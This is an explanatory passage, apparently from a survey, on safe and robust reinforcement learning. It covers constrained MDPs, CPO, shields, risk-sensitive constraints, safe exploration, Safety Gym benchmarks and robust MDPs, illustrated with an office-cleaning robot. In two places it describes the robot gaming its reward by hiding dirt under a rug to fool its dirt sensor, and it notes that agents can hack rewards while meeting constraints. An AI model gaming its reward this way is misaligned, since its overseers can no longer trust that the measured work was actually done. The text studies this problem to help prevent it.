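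Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. If a robot is safe a metre away from people, keeping three metres away only slows it down. Under a constraint, the multiplier can fall to zero once the robot is far enough away, whereas a fixed penalty on closeness would still push the robot to give up useful work for extra distance.

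This argument is weaker for harms without such a point. Fewer injuries are always better, but a constrained agent has no incentive to reduce injuries below the limit. The case for constraints also assumes that the cost function measures the right harms, and researchers disagree about how much constraints help when it doesn't.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method aims to satisfy the limit by the end of training, and policies along the way may exceed it. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Each update has five steps:

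1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the neural network would affect return and cost.
3. Consider only changes that keep the new policy within a KL divergence of δ from the current one, and whose predicted cost is within the limit. Choose the one with the highest predicted return.
4. If no such change exists, make one that only reduces cost.
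5. Shrink the change until the recorded data indicate that it satisfies the constraint.

CPO limits each update to a neighbourhood around the current policy, called the trust region, because its predictions about a new policy are based on the states the current policy visits, and a very different policy would visit other states. CPO also calculates a new multiplier at each update, which avoids the delay of gradually adjusting an old one.

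Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far an update can go wrong:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1. The CPO paper also derives an update that is guaranteed to respect the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical, and CPO approximates it.

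In experiments from 2017, CPO worked much better than the bound guarantees. It kept costs near the limit in simulated running and gathering tasks, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. In one task, the Lagrangian agent appeared safe until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler agents within the limit but could greatly reduce their returns.

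### Shields

Both methods teach the agent to avoid harm, so they offer little protection before it has learned. A shield is a separate program that predicts the result of each action the agent proposes and, if that result would break a rule, substitutes an allowed action before anything takes effect. Kushwaha and colleagues describe versions for continuous control that choose the allowed action closest to the proposed one. For example, if a robot arm's motor can take only a certain torque, the shield reduces any larger request to that maximum.

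A shield must keep the agent in states from which a safe action is still available. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can stop it in time, so the shield has to intervene earlier. Wachi and colleagues note that some shields use rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter this area before the light is green".

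Shields can work from the first day of training, regardless of what the agent has learned, but they need a rule that covers the harm and a model accurate enough to predict it. A shield that makes the office robot brake half a metre from the shelf is reliable on a dry floor but fails when the floor is wet.

### Which costs to limit

The standard constraint limits the expected cost, which is the average over episodes (separate runs of the task). A policy can therefore satisfy it despite rare disasters. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 25. One policy takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Another takes none in 98 per cent of episodes, but in the other 2 per cent every step is unsafe. Both have an expected cost of 20, so both satisfy the constraint.

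| Measure | Steady policy | Policy with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 |
| Share of episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Average cost in the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 400 |

Both policies satisfy the expected-cost limit. Researchers have proposed several alternatives that can tell them apart.

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. The second policy fails if at most 1 per cent of episodes may cost more than 25, but passes if 5 per cent may, because the constraint counts the bad episodes but ignores how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 per cent. With a CVaR limit of 25 on that 5 per cent, the second policy fails by a wide margin.

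A per-state constraint limits the expected cost of the next action in every state. It rules out a policy that reliably does something dangerous in some state, however rarely the agent gets there. But small risks can still accumulate over an episode. If each step independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63 per cent chance of at least one unsafe step. The strictest constraints, which shields are meant to enforce, allow no violation at any step.

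Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, so Wachi and colleagues point to a more cautious constraint on the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than this number, so designers who want a probability of at most 1 per cent can limit the expected number to 0.01 and use ordinary constrained RL. This may rule out some acceptable policies, because an episode with 50 unsafe steps counts 50 times rather than once. *TRC* (2023) adapts CPO's trust-region approach to CVaR, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) adapts it to per-state constraints that must hold with high probability.

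Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how much an average cost can obscure about individual episodes in practice. Their method, UCP, constrains the expected excess, which counts only the part of each episode's cost above the budget, so an episode under budget can't offset one over it. The policy receives a running total of its costs as an input, since the right action can depend on how much of the budget remains. They tested several versions on a simulated car that drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost budget of 25.

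| What the constraint limits | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost (plain Lagrangian agent) | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
| Expected excess, trained for many budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
| Expected excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The plain Lagrangian agent comfortably satisfies the standard constraint on average cost, yet it exceeds the budget in more than a quarter of its episodes. Nearly eliminating those episodes reduces the return by 18 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. The average may be all that matters for scratched paint, but individual episodes clearly matter too when the harm is injury.

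### Safe exploration

Safe exploration means staying within the limits during learning as well as afterwards. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained MDPs are safe only after training converges.

An algorithm's measured safety depends partly on how researchers count violations. If they subtract the limit from each episode's cost and add up the results, a cautious episode cancels out a harmful one, and the office robot's cycle of one shortcut and three careful routes counts as no violation. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard that requires the expected cost to be within the limit in every episode.

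To meet this standard, an agent should be pessimistic about costs and optimistic about rewards. Suppose the office robot, still limited to 0.25 broken vases per room, knows that its careful route breaks nothing and then discovers a new route. Before the first attempt, the new route might break a vase every time, so the robot can take it at most a quarter of the time. After five attempts without damage, the breakage rate could still be as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the robot can take the route about 55 per cent of the time. After 20 such attempts, the upper bound falls to 14 per cent, which is below the limit, so the robot can use the new route every time. If it had assumed the lowest plausible cost from the start, it might have broken many vases before correcting the mistake.

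Pessimism about cost keeps the robot safe but gives it no reason to try the new route, so the robot is also optimistic about reward. It assumes that a little-known route is as fast as the evidence allows, and tries the route whenever the cost limit permits. A wrong guess about reward only reduces performance, here by a few minutes, whereas a wrong guess about cost causes the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

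Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, starts with a baseline policy that its designers already know to be safe, and runs it until it has enough data to plan with. Before each later episode, it adds a margin to its cost estimates, to allow for uncertainty about the costs and transition probabilities, and a bonus to its reward estimates. It then solves a linear programme for the best policy. The bonus has to be larger when the baseline policy's cost is close to the limit, because the cost margins then leave less room to explore.

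They proved that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the limit, though the actual cost of a single unlucky episode can still exceed it. Total lost reward grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Halving the baseline's margin makes the guaranteed length of the opening phase about four times as long. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ over 200,000 episodes on a problem with only three states and found no violations.

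Larger problems need approximations. Vignola and colleagues train a model of the environment, draw several plausible versions of it, and require the policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them. They warn that an agent relying on optimism alone may never gather the data that would show a better policy to be safe, so their method also requires each policy to collect a certain amount of information. They tested it in simulation and on real robots. Like DOPE+, the method must start with at least one safe policy, because no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge.

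### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could compare constrained algorithms on the same tasks. It has three simulated robots, which are a simple point that moves and turns, a car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot can be set to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target. Each pairing of robot and task comes in two constrained levels of difficulty, giving 18 environments, and nine more without hazards are for debugging. The hazards include danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't just memorise a safe path.

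In the 2019 tests, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe interaction added a cost of 1, and the limit was a total cost of 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which are standard algorithms without constraints; a Lagrangian version of each; and CPO. They divided every score by PPO's score. In the table, violation is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The figures are averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each.

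| Algorithm (2019) | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to satisfying the constraint but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return, but its excess cost was still 59 per cent of PPO's. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, so by their rule CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods.

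This contradicted the 2017 results, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments were harder. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used to tighten the constraint. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results may not show any algorithm's best performance.

Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's return with the point robot but only 0.054 with Doggo, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing with Doggo. Doggo learned to walk in unconstrained training, and the point robot learned to avoid hazards in constrained training, but neither Lagrangian method taught Doggo to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

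Ray and colleagues expected better results from algorithms that remember past experience or learn a model of the environment, because the algorithms they tested had to keep encountering danger to learn about it. Later results support this. Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym, keeps the limit of 25. In its easier car-and-goal task, the one used in the comparison of constraints above, Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the best earlier returns within the limit were 22.1 without a learned model and 29.1 with one. UCP, which reuses stored experience, reached 33.3 in 2026. It beat all the baselines they tested in 16 navigation tasks, and matched or beat them in six tasks that limit a robot's speed.

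Much of that improvement seems to come from better learning in general. The plain Lagrangian version of their agent earned 36.7 on the same task, more than UCP and well above the earlier methods, at an average cost of 19.2. So the old way of handling constraints works far better with a stronger learning algorithm, at least on this task, and the new constraint mainly reduces the number of episodes that go over budget.

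Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tried giving each kind of harm its own limit. In a harder version of the task, with more hazards and with vases to avoid, UCP earned a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2 under a single combined limit. With separate limits of 15 for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them, it earned 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5.

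## How can a policy be made to withstand a changed environment?

A policy that earns a high return in training may earn much less in use, as when the office robot skidded on a wet floor. Robust RL aims to find policies whose return stays high when the environment changes. Its basic theory includes no cost limit and assumes that the reward function is correct.

### What can change

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts distribution shifts by where they occur in the interaction between agent and environment. In a dynamics shift, the same action in the same state has different results, for example when the floor is wet. In an observation shift, the environment behaves as before but the agent receives wrong information about it, perhaps from a dirty camera. Other shifts affect the agent's commands (a weak motor), their timing (a slow network), the reward signal, or the scene and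 the task.

The starting state can change too. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that an ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state. But a policy that is optimal from the usual starting state may act badly in states it never reaches from there. A robot that always starts at its charger may learn nothing about the kitchen and do badly when someone puts it there.

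These changes may happen by chance, or an adversary may choose the most damaging one. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, treats random disturbances as the easy test and adversarial ones as the hard test. Much of the theory includes an adversary even when no real one exists, because a policy that copes with the most damaging change in a range also copes with every other change in it.

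### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an MDP with an uncertainty set U, a collection of environments against which the policy must hold up. Write J_r(π, p) for the expected return of a policy π when the transition probabilities are p. The worst-case value of π is its lowest return anywhere in the set, and the agent looks for the policy that makes this value as high as possible:

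maximise over π the minimum over p in U of J_r(π, p)

Designers often estimate the transition probabilities from data and allow for every alternative within some distance, called the radius, of that estimate. Researchers describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent called nature then picks whichever of the allowed environments lowers the agent's return most.

This game is very hard to solve for an arbitrary set. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the old puzzle of whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. The agent earns reward only at its starting point, so nature tries to keep it away for as long as possible. In the set used for the proof, the average trip back can't take more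 steps than there are points, and nature achieves the lowest possible return only if such a round trip exists. Calculating the worst-case value would therefore solve the puzzle.

### Rectangularity

The usual solution is to assume rectangularity, which means that the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of those for any other. Every combination is then possible, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical positions.

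Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Rectangularity means that the transition probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in other states, so an algorithm can also find the worst case one state at a time. Researchers have studied uncertain transition probabilities since Satia and Lave in 1973, according to *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021). A fuller theory came only in 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, worked out the rectangular case.

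Their method rests on the robust Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the best worst-case return the agent can secure from state s. Then

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of p(s′) × V(s′)]

where U(s, a) contains the allowed transition probabilities for action a in state s. Without the "min", this is the standard Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP. A backup calculates the right-hand side from the current estimates of V and stores the result as the new estimate for s.

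Suppose the office robot has nearly finished a room and only has to get past the shelf. If it drives fast and brakes half a metre before the shelf, as it learned to do in training, it finishes in one minute. If it drives slowly, it takes two minutes but is safe on any floor. A robot that skids into the shelf breaks down and earns no more reward. Fast driving never caused a skid on the dry training floor, but the designers allow for floors on which it does so up to 30 per cent of the time.

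As before, γ is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for each minute in which the room is clean. A clean room is therefore worth 10, a room one minute from clean is worth 9, and a breakdown is worth 0. The backup compares the two actions:

| Action | Return on a dry floor | Worst case in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0) = 6.3 |
| Drive slowly | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

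An ordinary backup chooses fast driving and stores 9.0. The robust backup first takes the lower number for each action, then chooses slow driving and stores 8.1. A computer repeats this for every state, and each pass over the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. If γ is 0.9, the error falls to less than a tenth of its initial size in 22 passes.

### What rectangularity costs

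A rectangular set can contain environments that could never exist. Suppose the designers don't know whether the robot's tyres are new or worn. Worn tyres skid at the shelf 30 per cent of the time, and new tyres snag on the rug 30 per cent of the time. A robot that drives fast past both gets through 70 per cent of the time with either kind of tyre. But a rectangular set allows the worst case to be chosen separately for each place, so it includes worn tyres at the shelf combined with new tyres on the rug, and the robot then gets through only 49 per cent of the time. A robot trained against this set prepares for a danger that no real tyres pose. Uncertainty about how wet the floor is does not create this problem if water only makes skids more likely, because the wettest floor is then the worst case everywhere.

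Choosing each worst case separately also hides the benefit of learning from experience. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns to the same place every second step and chooses between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ at 0.9, a policy that ignores the past can guarantee a return of 2.37 by choosing at random. A policy that remembers the first result and always takes the right door afterwards guarantees 4.29. If the worst case were chosen separately for each door, neither would lead to a reward, and every policy would have a worst-case value of zero.

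Some weaker assumptions still allow efficient solutions. One is that nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in it, though the best policy may then have to act at random. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for r-rectangular sets, in which a few underlying factors can influence many states at once. However, Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is in a sense the weakest assumption under which the robust Bellman equation works for every choice of rewards, starting states and discount factor.

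### How large should the set be?

A larger set protects against more environments, but the policy may give up return in the environment the designers expect. The office robot's choice depends on the highest skid probability in the set:

| Highest skid probability in the set | Robot's choice | Guaranteed return | Return on a dry floor | Return on a floor with 30% skids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Fast | 9.0 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
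| 5% | Fast | 8.55 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 30% | Slow | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The robot switches to slow driving once the set includes skid probabilities above 10 per cent. Driving slowly lowers its reward by 0.9 on a dry floor and raises it by 1.8 on the wettest one. The 5 per cent set gives false assurance, because its designers have a guarantee of 8.55 but the robot behaves exactly as it would have without robust training and gets 6.3 on the wet floor.

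Collecting more data from the training environment doesn't solve this problem. Grand-Clément notes that if designers build the set from data, the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true transition probabilities. After 100 fast stops without a skid, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that the skid probability is below 3 per cent, which guarantees a return of 8.73. After 1,000 stops, the bound is 0.3 per cent and the guarantee rises to 8.97. But all these stops were on a dry floor, so more data shrinks the set around the training environment and leaves the wet floor outside it. To include the wet floor, the designers need other evidence, such as measurements of grip on wet floors.

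The measure of distance also matters. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), when distance is measured by KL divergence, the problem becomes ordinary RL if the radius is small enough. Beyond a certain radius, it becomes a "worst-path problem", in which the agent plans as if the worst outcome possible under the estimate always occurred. A KL set of any radius excludes outcomes with an estimated probability of exactly zero, because including them would make the divergence infinite. If a robot never skidded in training, even a very large KL set could therefore contain no skids.

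A set of possible environments can also be too large to be useful. If the designers included floors on which even slow driving always ended in a crash, the robot would gain nothing in the worst case by leaving its charger to clean.

Robust training often reduces the return only modestly when the environment stays the same. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) varied the radius in a game in which several agents must coordinate. With no change in the environment, robust training reduced the average return from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35. Under a large change, a radius of 0.1 raised the average return from 0.037 to 0.214, and a radius of 0.2 raised it to 0.254. Gains diminished at larger radii. The small loss could be noise, because there were three training runs and returns varied widely.

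In some problems, making a policy robust hardly worsens its performance in the expected conditions. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) studied systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a standard model in engineering. On ten randomly generated problems, the robust policies had far lower worst-case costs than the ordinary ones and only slightly higher costs in the expected conditions.

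### Training on many environments

Exact robust backups need few enough states to list and an explicit uncertainty set. Engineers building a walking robot have a neural network and a simulator instead, so they vary the simulator during training.

Domain randomisation draws new settings, such as friction, mass or delay, for each training episode. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces its history in robotics. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures and lighting, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, Peng and colleagues varied masses, friction and delays, and their policy pushed objects on a real robot without further training. In 2019, OpenAI widened the ranges as its policy improved and taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. But randomisation alone was not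 enough for another team working with a four-legged robot, who first had to model its motors more accurately. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language models that use software tools, replacing physical changes with noisy text, temporary errors and irrelevant tools.

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the sampled environments, so the resulting policy can do badly in a rare one. Suppose that one training floor in five has the 30 per cent skid probability, and the robot can't tell which. Fast driving then has an average return of 8.46 and slow driving 8.1, so the robot learns to drive fast and gets only 6.3 on the wet floors. It would learn to drive slowly only if more than a third of the floors were wet. EPOpt takes a middle course by maximising the average over the worst sampled cases, which is the CVaR idea applied to return. According to He and Xu, this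 caution helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, but otherwise lowers performance needlessly.

Adversarial training replaces random sampling with a second learning agent that tries to make the first one fail. In robust adversarial RL (RARL), introduced in 2017, the adversary pushes a simulated robot with limited force, and the two agents take turns learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that walking robots trained this way keep their centre of gravity lower. It adds that RARL provides no formal guarantee, whereas a robust version of Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, provides an exact one for small problems with an explicit uncertainty set. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that the two agents also have to be well matched.

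### How the methods compare

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) tested these approaches on five simulated robots. For example, it varied a two-legged walker's ground friction from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), along with the masses of its torso and thigh. It compared ordinary training (the TD3 algorithm), domain randomisation, RARL and a worst-case method called M2TD3. M2TD3 learns to predict the return under different physical settings, then alternates between finding the settings with the lowest predicted return and improving the policy under them. Scores in the table are scaled so that ordinary training is 0 and M2TD3 is 1.

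| Method | Score in the worst environment | Average score over all environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Worst-case training (M2TD3) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Worst-case training scored best in the worst case and domain randomisation scored best on average, and each beat ordinary training on both measures. RARL improved the worst case but did worse on average than ordinary training. Its adversary applies forces, while the tests changed masses and friction, which may partly explain its poor results. Scores varied a lot between training runs. On one robot, HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did as well as M2TD3 even in the worst environment. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is so stable that caution helps little.

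None of these uncertainty sets is rectangular, because a heavier torso changes the robot's dynamics in every state at once. With a rectangular set, the worst case is equally bad whether the environment changes at every step or is fixed at the start. With these sets, a changing environment may be worse than any fixed one, so a method that trains against a constantly changing adversary may prepare the policy for a different problem from the one it will face.

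In a much broader 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained 6 standard and 14 robust algorithms and tested them in 220 changed conditions, covering walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. The robust algorithms led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by only 5.1 under the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Part of this lead came from better underlying algorithms. Compared with the standard algorithms they build on, robust methods that train by interacting with an environment gained about 6 points, and those that learn from fixed datasets gained between −0.1 and 3.8.

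A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it would do best. Domain randomisation performed best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delayed actions. A method trained against false observations performed best under disturbed observations and also under disturbed actions, though it trained for about 5 million steps, while most comparable methods trained for 2 million. When several changes occurred together, the two strongest algorithms that Chen and colleagues tested fell below half their normal scores.

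The policy can also adapt to its environment. He and Xu describe rapid motor adaptation, in which a four-legged robot infers the current conditions from its recent movements and adjusts within a fraction of a second. Like the agent with the two doors, it uses experience to work out which environment it is in, so it need not be cautious everywhere. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) has the policy keep learning on the real robot for the same purpose, because wide randomisation ranges tend to produce robust but inefficient policies.

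### What a robust guarantee does not cover

A worst-case guarantee applies only to environments in the set, and designers can easily leave out the changes that matter. Chen and colleagues tested a model that had learned to insert a battery into a computer mouse from camera images. It kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity they tried, but only 33 per cent when they blurred the images. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much as the blur did but had almost no effect on performance. A set of all images within a certain numerical distance of the original would therefore be a poor guide to what the model can withstand.

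Domain randomisation and adversarial training offer even less certainty, because their success in simulation has been tested but not proven. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known theoretical limits on how much performance a randomised policy loses in the real world apply only when the number of possible actions is finite. They therefore don't cover most robots, which can vary their movements continuously.

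Robustness to changed dynamics also doesn't correct a reward that was wrong from the start. Suppose the office robot can again fool its dirt sensor by hiding dirt under the rug. This still returns 9.0 on any floor, because the robot doesn't have to pass the shelf. Cleaning properly returns 5.9 on a dry floor and 5.3 in the worst case, because the robot has to spend a sixth minute driving slowly. Robust training therefore increases the advantage of hiding the dirt from 3.1 to 3.7. Designers can also include alternative rewards in the uncertainty set, but they then have to think of one that penalises the hidden dirt.

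## Can the three aims be written as one optimisation problem?

A constrained MDP takes the reward as correct and the environment as fixed. A robust MDP lets the environment vary but, in its basic form, sets no limit on cost. Designers who are unsure of the reward, the costs and the environment can combine the two. Let R be a set of rewards that might be the true one, C a set of possible cost functions, and U the uncertainty set of environments. The joint problem is to

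maximise over π the minimum over r in R and p in U of J_r(π, p)

subject to J_c(π, p) ≤ d for every c in C and every p in U

If the true reward, the true cost and the real environment all lie in these sets, the solution's true return is at least a known value, and its expected cost stays within the limit.

### Recovering the separate problems

This formula combines parts that researchers have mostly published separately. Shrinking one of its uncertainty sets to a single member removes that uncertainty, and dropping the limit removes the constraint.

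| What is uncertain | Cost limit | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Ordinary MDP |
| Nothing | Yes | Constrained MDP |
| Environment | No | Robust MDP |
| Environment | Yes | Robust constrained MDP |
| Reward | No | Reward-robust RL |
| Cost | Yes | Constrained MDP with uncertain costs |

The robust constrained MDP already combines two of the three aims, constraints and robustness. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) notes that this model becomes a robust MDP when there are no constraints and a constrained MDP when there is only one possible environment. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) keeps the worst case for return separate from the worst case for cost, because a shift can affect them independently. For example, the office robot may clean most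 slowly on one floor and break the most vases on another, and designers want the guarantees on return and cost to hold on both floors.

*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), a paper on deploying swarms of robots, allows for uncertain costs. It adds an unknown error to the cost of each state and action, and assumes that the designers know only the range of possible errors. Suppose the office robot's designers think the cost of a broken vase could be anything from 1 to 1.5, and the limit is still 0.25. To stay within the limit even if the cost is 1.5, the robot can take its shortcut only one time in six, compared with one time in four when the cost was known to be 1.

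The closest published work to the whole formula may be *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In its problem, an opponent picks the function that scores the agent's occupancy measure, and both reward-robust RL and constrained RL are special cases. A formula that covers only costs would not be enough because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward.

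Grand-Clément describes uncertain rewards as somewhat easier to handle than uncertain transition probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure doesn't depend on the reward, so its return varies linearly with the reward, but changing the transition probabilities also changes how often the policy visits each state.

The difficulty with rewards is choosing the set. Suppose the designers of the office robot allow for the dirt sensor's reward being too high by up to 0.3 in any state. If the errors in different states are independent, the worst case is a reward 0.3 lower in every minute. Hiding the dirt then returns 6.0 instead of 9.0, and cleaning properly returns 2.9 instead of 5.9, so the robot still hides the dirt. A useful set has to allow larger errors in some states than in others, but designers who could list the faulty states would already have corrected the reward. A reference policy can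 help without such a list, because the designers can trust the proxy more in situations that often arise under that policy.

### Cost limits as a game over prices

Designers can rewrite a cost limit as uncertainty about the reward. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then sets the price of harm, λ, so as to make

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent raises the price without end and the value falls towards minus infinity. If the policy is under the limit, a positive price would only help the agent, so the opponent sets λ to zero and the agent keeps its ordinary return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit.

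The same game is a case of reward-robust RL, in which the opponent chooses the reward from a set. An allowance of (1 − γ)d per time step has a discounted sum of d, so choosing a Lagrange multiplier λ is equivalent to choosing the reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d). "Robust General Utility" keeps the set of rewards bounded by capping the multipliers, on the condition that at least one optimal multiplier is within the cap.

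For the office robot, with a limit of 0.25 and prices capped at 2, the game looks like this:

| Policy | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the careful route | 5.90 | 6.40 | 5.90 |
| Always take the shortcut | 6.56 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| Take the shortcut one time in four | 6.07 | 6.07 | 6.07 |

The policy that uses exactly its allowance gets the same score at any penalty rate, and it has the best worst-case score. The cap on the penalty rate has to be above 0.656, the value of the shortcut, or the robot will take the shortcut every time.

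In this game the opponent moves second. Lagrangian training reverses the order by setting the penalty weight on constraint violations first and then letting the agent respond. The two orders give the same value only when the duality gap is zero.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy departs from a reference policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that this penalty has the same effect as an opponent who tampers with the reward. In a problem with a single step, the usual version with a KL penalty is to

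maximise E_π[r] − (1/β) × KL(π from π₀)

where E_π is the average under the new policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and a smaller β means a stronger penalty. The equivalent opponent subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward for each action a, subject to

the sum over a of π₀(a) × exp(β × Δ(a)) ≤ 1

Under this condition, the opponent can lower the reward for some actions only by raising it for others. The most damaging choice is Δ(a) = (1/β) × log(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)), which lowers the reward for actions that the new policy takes more often than the reference policy did. The average of Δ over the new policy's actions equals the KL penalty. The penalised score is therefore the lowest average reward the agent can receive against any opponent that obeys the condition.

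Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between two actions, the estimated rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| Action | Reference policy | Penalised policy | Estimated reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73% | 1 | 0.62 |
| B | 50% | 27% | 0 | 0.62 |

The penalised policy averages at least 0.62 under every reward in the opponent's set. A policy that always chose A would average 1 under the estimated reward but would be guaranteed only 0.31 across the set. Under the reward that is worst for the penalised policy, the two actions are worth the same, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing A more often.

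Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern over many steps in a small gridworld, where an agent earns 5 points for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises it for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects the agent against larger changes but also lowers the value it can guarantee.

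Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a much more general version of the result. It holds for any concave function of the occupancy measure, which includes imitating an expert as well as maximising a reward with a penalty. In their version, the opponent is penalised for changing the reward instead of facing a fixed limit. They also proved that the penalised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward, so a penalty that developers added to encourage exploration also makes the agent hedge against changes in the reward.

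Designers can't tell from the equivalence whether the opponent's set includes the mistake in their own proxy. With a KL penalty and β at 1, an opponent can lower the reward for an action by at most log(1/π₀(a)). If the reference policy gives some answer one time in a thousand, the guarantee covers a proxy that overrates this answer by up to 6.9 points. An error of 20 points falls outside the set. Designers can enlarge the set by strengthening the penalty, but the policy then stays closer to the reference policy everywhere, including where the proxy is right.

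### A guarantee for correlated proxies

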